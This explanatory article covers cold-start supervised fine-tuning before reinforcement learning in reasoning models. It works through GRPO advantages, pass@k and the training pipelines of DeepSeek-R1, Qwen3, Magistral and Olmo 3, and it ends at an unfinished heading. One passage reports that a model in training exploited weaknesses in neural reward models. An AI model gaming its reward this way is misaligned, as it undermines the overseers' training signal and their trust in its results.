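# Cold-start supervised training before reinforcement learning in reasoning models, and the filtering of synthetic reasoning traces

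## Background: learning to reason by imitation and by reward

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually train one in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions written by people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself, and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. Developers call the first stage a "cold start" when it mainly prepares the model for the second.

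### Tokens, base models and traces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

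Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts a very large body of text well. The resulting base model continues text more readily than it answers questions. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and the final answer. Lambert uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A trace might list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, keep a running total (5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58, 77) and then state the answer, 77. Another trace might list 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, leaving out 2 and 7 and counting 9 as a prime, and still reach 77 because the errors cancel. These errors are easy to spot in a short sum, but traces for hard problems run to thousands of tokens,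 where it is much harder to tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### What supervised fine-tuning optimizes

The training data for SFT consist of questions x, each with an example trace z* and an answer y*. The objective, in the notation of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, is to maximize the log-probability of trace and answer given the question:

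$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z^*, y^* \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right]$$

Here π_θ is the model with parameters θ, the tokens t_1 to t_N are the trace followed by the answer, and the expectation is an average over the dataset. Trainers use the question only as context and mask its tokens out of the sum, so the model does not learn to write questions.

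Each term in the sum on the right corresponds to one token of the example. The model predicts that token from the question and the example's earlier tokens, and the update makes the token more probable. A token the model already gives a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 contributes about −4.6. Training therefore acts mostly where the example differs from what the model would have written.

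A model can learn a good deal this way, including the layout of a trace, the habit of working in small steps or of checking a result, when to stop, and some of the mathematics. But the training objective has no term for whether a statement is true. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes several training methods as one formula, in which each token's gradient is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the method. For SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every token. If the lucky trace about primes is in the dataset, the incorrect "9" in its list of primes gets the same coefficient as the correct "11". The tokens of the final answer also get a coefficient of 1, and they make up a tiny share of a long trace.

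Another gap is that during SFT the model always continues from the example's earlier tokens, never from its own mistakes. If the examples contain errors and recoveries, the model may learn what recovery looks like, but the training never tests whether it can recover from its own errors.

Lambert gives a rule of thumb that models can recover from some noise in their fine-tuning data if later training stages follow. The rule is about instruction data in general, so it may not apply to unsound reasoning.

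### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly relied on a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly released family of models, replaced that network with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function takes a question x and a response y and returns

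$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In mathematics, the function extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with a stored one. In programming, it can run the code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* set α to 10. Its objective also subtracts a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes since then have dropped the penalty.

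For the prime-number problem, the check tests only whether the final number equals 77, not whether the list of primes is correct. Both traces earn the full reward, while a careful trace that ends on 76 because of an error in the last addition earns nothing. Wang and colleagues write that the objective reinforces any trace that yields a correct answer. They rightly count this as an advantage over SFT, since the model no longer has to mimic one particular path to a solution and may find a better one. However, it also means that training reinforces the lucky trace.

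### GRPO, step by step

A reward is just a number attached to a finished attempt, and an algorithm has to turn it into changes in the model's parameters. *Tulu 3* used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect and then measures each attempt against the prediction. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it by measuring attempts at the same problem against each other. One round goes like this:

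1. Sample a group of G attempts at one question from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known application of GRPO, used 16.
2. Give each attempt its reward, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
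5. Change the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

In symbols, attempt i with reward r_i has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A clipping rule removes any further push on a probability in the direction the advantage favours once updates have moved it that way beyond a set ratio to its value at the time of sampling. The original form of GRPO also keeps a KL penalty.

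Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero because the 4 positive ones total about +6.9 and the 12 negative ones total about −6.9.

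Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the general form. If a share p of the attempts succeeds, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a correct attempt and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. For a group of 16 that gives:

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
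| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

GRPO therefore mostly reinforces rare successes on hard problems and mostly suppresses rare failures on easy ones. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Some researchers dispute dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the advantages in the example above would be +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert points out that the division favours questions on which nearly all attempts agree, and that removing it gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the most instructive.

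Mroueh also proved that over repeated rounds of an idealized GRPO without clipping, the success rate on a question settles at a value higher than the starting model's, provided that the starting rate is above zero. In the theorem, any trace with a reward of 1 is a success, including one that reaches the right answer by luck.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the trace that counts 9 as a prime is among the 4 correct attempts, its false step receives an advantage of +1.73, like every other token in the trace. Training can still make the false step less likely over many rounds if attempts containing it fail more often than attempts without it.

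An alternative is to score every step. *DeepSeekMath* did this with a trained step-scoring model and got better results than with scores on whole attempts. But *DeepSeek-R1* used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, because it observed that the model being trained exploits weaknesses in neural reward models during large-scale training.

### Measuring what a model can reach: pass@k

The usual measure of success is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries has a pass@1 of 0.02 but a pass@50 of about 0.64, so a large k can reveal solutions that the model produces only occasionally.

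One could estimate pass@k by measuring the success rate p and computing 1 − (1−p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this gives consistently low estimates when p itself comes from a limited sample. The standard estimator asks instead how likely it is that k attempts, drawn without replacement from n recorded attempts of which c are correct, all turn out wrong:

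$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the same 16 attempts, 4 of them correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or about 0.73. The simpler formula gives 0.68.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k before and after reinforcement learning helps separate two kinds of improvement. If both rise, the model now solves problems that it would rarely or never have solved in k tries. If only pass@1 rises, training has made existing solutions more frequent. *DeepSeekMath* reported something close to the second pattern for a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over k attempts but left pass@k unchanged. The paper suggests a possible reason: the training reused questions from the SFT stage and a simple sampling method. Results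 from one early model on two benchmarks can't settle whether reinforcement learning discovers new capabilities or draws out what pretraining supplied, and Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, still lists this as an open question.

Pass@k, like the reward, depends only on the final answer. With enough tries, a model will reach some correct answers through wrong reasoning, and these count as successes.

### One's own samples and another model's

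In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. Data that the policy has just generated are on-policy, and data from another source are off-policy. Strictly, on-policy data must come from the current version of the model, but Lambert notes that writers on language models often use the term more loosely, for samples from a recent checkpoint. GRPO training often departs slightly from the strict definition, because it takes several update steps on one batch of attempts before sampling again. SFT on traces from a teacher model is off-policy under either definition.

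Whether training traces come from a teacher or from the student itself affects how far training moves the model. A teacher's trace may contain steps that the student would almost never write, and SFT changes the model most at those steps. An on-policy method can only reweight attempts that the student already produces with some frequency, so its updates stay near the student's existing behaviour. It therefore can't teach a solution method that the student never samples, because that method never earns a reward, whereas a teacher's trace can demonstrate it directly.

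*DeepSeekMath* includes a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of the data's source. Both arms fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sampled solutions with correct answers, all weighted equally. One arm sampled its solutions from the initial SFT model, and the other from the model as it changed during training. The two did about equally well at first, but the arm with fresh samples later pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks, as expected, because the old samples no longer resembled the model's own output. GRPO, which also makes wrong attempts less likely, did better still.

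Training on a model's own fresh samples also helps it keep its older skills. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between the trained model and its base, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets of other tasks. To find out why reinforcement learning drifts less from the base model than SFT does, the paper compared on-policy and offline training on science questions, each with and without a term that lowers the probability of bad answers. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the offline ones with much less drift, and the added term made no difference to the drift. This is compatible with GRPO's advantage in *DeepSeekMath*, though that paper measured accuracy on the trained task, not forgetting.

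SFT can have the same benefit. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT forgot substantially less when its data were regenerated from the current model at every epoch (one pass through the training set), or when it used traces produced during a reinforcement learning run. Sampling the data once from the initial model was not enough to get this reduction. A cold start on a teacher's traces is further from on-policy than any of these, because another model wrote the traces and they stay the same while the student changes.

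## What a cold start is: the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline and its variants

A cold start is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the usual sequence as a chain of parameter settings:

$$\theta_{\text{base}} \xrightarrow[\text{cold-start SFT}]{\mathcal{D}^{+}_{\text{off}}} \theta_{\text{SFT}} \xrightarrow[\text{reinforcement learning}]{\mathcal{D}^{\text{roll}}_{t}} \theta_{\text{RL}}$$

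The set above the left arrow is a fixed collection of traces that the trainers selected as correct or high quality. The set above the right arrow consists of rollouts, which are complete attempts the model generates during training. The trainers typically don't reuse the selected traces once reinforcement learning begins.

### What the term leaves out

Several other kinds of training use the same loss function, and some use the same data.

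Instruction tuning is SFT on requests paired with finished responses, which usually contain no long reasoning trace. A model can therefore have had plenty of SFT without a cold start. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, says that Magistral Medium had no cold start. But the model's reinforcement learning began from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

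Distillation can use the same SFT as a cold start, but without reinforcement learning afterward. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on traces curated with R1, and released them without any reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction among open models, separating the original Sky-T1, which stopped after SFT, from Light-R1 and the Phi-4 reasoning models, which went on to reinforcement learning. If someone later trains a distilled model with reinforcement learning, its earlier SFT becomes a cold start.

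Reasoning traces can also enter earlier, in midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes thinking traces in a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for later stages. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), which describes a model from the Chinese company Meituan, uses the term "cold-start training" to cover both the model's reasoning-heavy midtraining and its compact SFT phase. Under the narrower definition, only the SFT phase counts. The boundary is partly a convention, though, and a base model trained on many traces in midtraining begins SFT with an advantage over one that wasn't.

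Finally, some developers run SFT between two rounds of reinforcement learning. They usually train on traces from the model the earlier round produced, often mixed with data for other skills. R1 and Qwen3 both do this, in different ways.

A few authors use the term in the opposite sense. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a paper on hateful memes, uses "cold-start" for GRPO with no SFT beforehand. The confusion is understandable because *DeepSeek-R1* uses the term both ways. It says that fine-tuning avoids the "early unstable cold start phase" of reinforcement learning from a base model, and then calls the fine-tuning data "cold-start data". The term now usually refers to the fine-tuning.

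### R1-Zero: reward alone

DeepSeek built two reasoning models on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. For R1-Zero, it skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly. A short template required the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags, but didn't specify how to reason. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags.

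During the run, pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper's first version gave 71.0%, which other reports from 2025 quote. The traces grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the supplement to the version in *Nature*, reports that accuracy on the hardest of five levels in the MATH dataset rose from about 55% to 90%. It also reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had given the model no fine-tuning examples of such checking.

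According to the supplement, however, the base model had already seen a significant volume of reasoning traces, because its pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. R1-Zero therefore shows that this base model could do without a cold start, but it is weaker evidence about base models pretrained on fewer reasoning traces.

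R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read. It mixed languages within a trace, perhaps because the pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. It often lacked formatting, and after the trace it gave only the final answer, with no explanation. None of this lowered the model's reward as long as the tags were in place and the answer was right.

### How DeepSeek made the cold-start traces

DeepSeek addressed these faults by changing the starting point for reinforcement learning. In the supplement, it calls the motive "primarily product-driven", because users find a trace more engaging when it reads like a person thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek concedes that this style may create unwarranted trust, and attributes the vivid patterns mainly to its own design choices. It also gave a technical motive in the paper's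 first version, asking whether a small amount of good data could speed up reinforcement learning or improve its result.

For most reasoning problems the recipe ran roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied problems.
2. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each, at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature rescales a model's probabilities before sampling. At 1.0 they stay as they are, which gives more varied text than the 0.6 that DeepSeek used for evaluation.
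3. Programs removed traces with wrong final answers, using the algebra library SymPy to recognize equal expressions in different forms. Other rules removed repetitive text and mixed languages.
4. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model received these as examples and rewrote more traces in the same manner, and people checked its output.
5. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, refined the wording of the traces and translated them into the language of the question where necessary. It also wrote a readable solution from each trace, under an instruction to add no new steps or conclusions.

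DeepSeek collected 5,151 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but had to create test cases because neither site publishes its originals. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then chose from the rest those that exposed faulty submissions. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote very short traces for sums such as 1 + 1, to keep answers to trivial questions concise.

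R1-Zero generated its traces without seeing the answers, so each correct answer came from a real attempt at the problem. But people and DeepSeek-V3 edited the traces before R1 was trained on them, so R1 did not learn from the exact text that had led R1-Zero to its answers. A fluent edit can hide a gap in the argument or introduce a new one. The programs checked answers and format, and human reviewers checked the rewritten traces for "quality and consistency", which may or may not have included checking each line of the mathematics.

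### From cold start to R1

DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the cold-start traces for two to three epochs. It calls the resulting checkpoint Dev1.

DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, much as it had for R1-Zero. The training set included 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, along with programming tasks. Because the cold start alone had not stopped the mixing of languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a test on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent throughout training, while mathematics scores held steady and programming scores fell slightly. The checkpoint after this stage is Dev2.

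Dev2 then served as the source of a much larger SFT set. DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem and kept only the correct ones. For problems that no simple rule could grade, it showed DeepSeek-V3 the question, a reference answer and the response, and asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect. The example prompt told this judge to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. To these it added writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. The final set looked like this:

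| Domain | Samples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

That comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek produced Dev3 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on them instead of continuing to train Dev2. The first cold start and the first round of reinforcement learning therefore affected the final model only through the text that Dev2 wrote. The 800,000-sample stage functions as a second, far larger cold start, since it trains a base model largely on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek and most later writers use "cold start" only for the few thousand traces at the beginning.

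The last stage, which produced R1, was reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Mathematics, code and logic tasks still used rule-based rewards. For general requests, reward models scored helpfulness on the final summary alone and harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning trace.

The few thousand cold-start traces took more compute than their number suggests, because R1-Zero had to be trained first to write them. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, compared with 5,000 for creating the SFT data and 41,000 for training R1.

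### What the checkpoints scored

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for every stage, and the table below shows them for four of the benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as length limits, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model rates a response above a reference response.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (first RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (second RL) |
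|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but scores 19 points lower on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. Dev1's AIME score of 59.0% is still a large gain over the base model's 15.6%, given that Dev1 was trained on a few thousand examples and had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

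A fairer test of the cold start compares R1-Zero with Dev2, since both have had reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Dev2 scores 13.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 3.9 points lower on AIME. This comparison is still imperfect, because Dev2 also trained under the language reward and R1-Zero's run took about two and a half times as many GPU-hours as all of R1's training. The table gives good evidence that the cold start made the model more usable, but little evidence on whether it made the model better at mathematics. R1 itself scores only 1.9 points above R1-Zero on AIME.

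Dev3, the base model fine-tuned on Dev2's filtered output plus general data, matched or beat Dev2 on all four benchmarks. Fine-tuning on text could therefore give a fresh copy of the base model most of what reinforcement learning had added.

### How later pipelines differ

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes R1 and Qwen3 as the same basic pipeline under different names. It also notes that frontier pipelines run in a loop, in which each stage supplies material for the next. This is a fair account of the order of the stages, but developers differ widely in how much they rely on the cold start.

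**Qwen3.** Alibaba deliberately kept the cold start small. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says the aim was to instil basic reasoning patterns without pushing for high scores yet, and recommends using as few samples and training steps as possible. It doesn't give the number of samples used. Alibaba generated the traces with QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model of its own, and filtered them strictly. It also dropped problems that an ordinary chat model could solve without writing out its reasoning, so that Qwen3 would not learn from superficial guesses.

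Reinforcement learning then used only 3,995 problems, none from the cold start. In 170 training steps, the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024. The model already reasoned well at 70.1, so "small" here refers to the number of traces in the cold start, not the ability of the model it produced.

Unlike R1's, the SFT that followed was meant to produce a single model that could answer with or without a reasoning trace. Alibaba continued training the reinforcement-learned model on a mixture of both kinds of answer, whereas DeepSeek had gone back to the base model at this point. To preserve the skills the model had just gained, Alibaba had it generate the reasoning examples itself from the cold-start problems. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task. For its smaller models, Alibaba replaced the four stages with distillation from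 the large ones, which took a tenth of the GPU-hours and gave better preliminary results on both pass@1 and pass@64.

**Magistral.** Mistral used both designs. It trained Magistral Medium with reinforcement learning alone, which raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.8 to 73.6. Medium then served as the teacher for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Mistral collected correct traces from Medium's training run, leaving out the early ones, which were short. It limited the number of traces per problem and repeated harder problems so that easy ones would not dominate. It also added Medium's answers to a wide range of public prompts, and ordinary instruction data made up 10% of the mix. Mistral trained Small on this mix for four epochs of SFT, then applied reinforcement learning.

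*Magistral* includes a comparison that R1's checkpoints can't provide, because it trained the same 24-billion-parameter model in three ways:

| Benchmark | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

Reinforcement learning ended about 5 to 11 points higher in mathematics and programming with the cold start than without it, but no higher in science. Under a majority vote over 64 attempts, the order on AIME 2024 reverses, and SFT alone scores 90.0 against 83.3 for the full sequence. That gap is only two problems on a 30-problem exam, and the two tie on AIME 2025, so I would not draw a strong conclusion from it.

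The middle column conflicts with a result from DeepSeek. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 47.0 on AIME 2024, while distillation from R1 brought the same model to 72.6. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation, whereas Mistral found the two methods about equal. However, Mistral started from an instruction-tuned model and used different problems and a modified version of GRPO, so the two experiments don't show what caused the difference.

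For **Olmo 3**, Ettinger and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI instead used a very large SFT dataset, with 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.25 million for the 32-billion-parameter model. QwQ-32B generated most of the traces for mathematics, programming and precise instruction following, and DeepSeek-R1 generated those for chat and safety. Between SFT and reinforcement learning, they added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

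They added DPO because more SFT on traces from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse. Training it to prefer the same traces over responses from weaker models improved it. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 after SFT, 76.0 after DPO, 76.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 80.6 after 2,300 steps. Most of the final score was thus in place before reinforcement learning began, whereas R1's Dev1 scored 59.0. Reinforcement learning made a much bigger difference on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, where the score rose from 34.4 after DPO to 68.1.

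**DeepSeek-V4.** DeepSeek has since rearranged its own pipeline. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and other domains, each of which goes through SFT and then GRPO. The account gives no size for these SFT sets. In place of a final round of mixed reinforcement learning, DeepSeek merges more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The student writes its own attempts, and training pulls its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialists. For specialists π_E1 to π_EN with weights w_i, the loss is

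$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Unlike ordinary SFT, on-policy distillation trains the student on its own mistakes, because the student writes the text and the teacher only corrects it. In this design, each specialist still gets a cold start. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which documents a later release, calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation the standard paradigm. It attributes essentially all of its gains to better synthetic data and training environments, and none to new algorithms.

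Side by side, the designs compare as follows:

| Model | Size of cold start | Source of traces | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Thousands | R1-Zero, edited by people and DeepSeek-V3 | RL; SFT of the base model on 804,745 samples; RL |
| Qwen3 (largest models) | Small, number not given | QwQ-32B | RL; SFT to add answers without a trace; RL |
| Magistral Medium | None | None | RL |
| Magistral Small | Not given | Magistral Medium | RL |
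| Olmo 3 Think | About 2.3 million | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | DPO; RL |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not given, one set per specialist | Not given | RL for each specialist; on-policy distillation |

### What developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published comparable training recipes for their leading reasoning models. Outsiders don't know how many traces these companies use before reinforcement learning, who or what writes them, or how they filter them. Everything above therefore comes from developers who release their models' weights, and closed models may be trained differently.

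Developers who release a model's weights don't always disclose its full training recipe either. Alibaba and Mistral name their teacher models but not the number of traces. Ettinger and colleagues released their data for every stage, and object that the leading open research on RLVR builds on models whose pretraining and midtraining data are secret. With such a model, outsiders can't tell whether a run "without a cold start" began from a base model already trained on thousands of traces, or even on the test problems. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a separate set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from their own base model, after removing problems that overlapped with its earlier training data.

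## What supervised traces give reinforcement learning to work with

The usual case for a cold start is an argument about reward. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for models that handle images as well as text, states it briefly: reinforcement learning often needs a reasonably good starting point to work at all. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning teaches a model only when some attempts at a problem earn more reward than others.
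2. An unprepared model may almost never solve a hard problem, so nearly all of its attempts earn the same reward of zero.
3. Imitating worked traces raises the model's success rate.

If all three hold, a cold start can keep a training run from stalling. But they don't always hold, and a cold start can also help in ways the argument doesn't cover.

### How often a group teaches nothing

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all attempts in a group of 16 fail with probability (1−p)^16 and all succeed with probability p^16.

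| Success rate | Groups with no success | Groups with only successes | Groups that teach something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 19% | 81% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model needs about 63 groups of 16 attempts to produce one correct attempt on average. Raising the group size from 16 to 64 quadruples the compute per group, but 94% of groups still contain no correct attempt at a success rate of 0.1%, and 53% at 1%.

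These figures apply when all problems are equally hard. When difficulty varies, the same average success rate gives fewer useful groups. For example, the model might solve a tenth of the problems 10% of the time and never solve the rest. Its average success rate is then 1%, but only 8% of groups contain a success, compared with 15% if it solved every problem 1% of the time.

A developer can sometimes avoid the difficulty by choosing easier problems instead of preparing the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 responses to each problem before training and kept only the problems with 1 to 15 correct responses. This works only if the model can solve some of the problems. Their smaller models never solved a set of graph puzzles in 16 tries, so the researchers used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for those puzzles.

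### Starting from almost no successes

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much training on reward alone can improve a model that rarely succeeds. The experiments trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with ordinary instruction tuning, on each of eight kinds of puzzle. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and another 0.1 for putting the reasoning and answer in the right tags. The table shows six of the puzzles. Its last column applies the formula above to the starting score, and is only a rough guide because puzzles vary in difficulty and the experiments used PPO as well as GRPO.

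| Puzzle | Score before training (%) | Score after RL alone (%) | Groups of 16 with no success at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 0.0 | About 100% |
| Countdown | 0.4 | 47.9 | 94% |
| Advanced Geometry | 1.5 | 30.9 | 79% |
| Arc-1D | 1.8 | 23.4 | 75% |
| List Functions | 19.9 | 71.2 | 3% |
| Zebra Puzzles | 25.4 | 26.5 | 1% |

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model solved one puzzle in 250 at the start of training and nearly half by the end, so a model with a very low success rate doesn't always need a cold start. GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, and a method that works on one Countdown puzzle may well work on others.

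Sudoku fits the argument much better. The reward settled at 0.1, exactly the partial credit for using the tags correctly. The model had learned the format from that credit, but nothing about filling in the grid.

The Zebra Puzzles, which ask questions such as who lives in which house, were a different kind of failure. The model was right a quarter of the time, so most groups should have contained both successes and failures. Learning requires that mixture, but it wasn't enough here, and training added only about one point. The model may have been guessing, since a random choice among four names would also be right a quarter of the time. If most of the early successes were guesses, reinforcing them would not have taught the model much.

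Cai and colleagues also tried a cold start on self-generated data. They collected traces from the trained copies, fine-tuned the original model on them and ran reinforcement learning again. This beat reinforcement learning alone on nearly all the tasks, although the traces came from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, as R1's did. There were no correct Sudoku traces to collect, so the researchers wrote a program that solves the grid by search and describes its steps in words. After fine-tuning on those traces and then reinforcement learning, the same 3-billion-parameter model solved up to 28.9% of the grids.

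### What imitation adds when the model already succeeds

Many models begin reinforcement learning with a much higher success rate after supervised training on reasoning traces. In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start*, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, which takes both images and text. They gathered 50,000 questions about charts, diagrams and geometry, generated traces with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, and kept those with correct answers. They then ran GRPO on the same questions. The scores are averages over four visual mathematics benchmarks.

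| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| SFT only | 49.5 | 53.6 |
| RL only | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 50.8 | 55.7 |

SFT raised the success rate, as the argument requires, but the cold start improved the final score by only 2.1 points in the smaller model and 0.6 in the larger, compared with reinforcement learning alone. The 0.6-point difference could easily be chance, and the larger model did slightly better without the cold start on two of the four benchmarks. Small gains are to be expected here because both models already answered 40% to 50% of the questions correctly, so they were unlikely to get no reward.

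When a cold start does help such a model, it must do more than produce the first few successes. It may supply four things: a format that a program can read, stable training, useful habits such as checking and backtracking, and new knowledge or skill.

### A readable format

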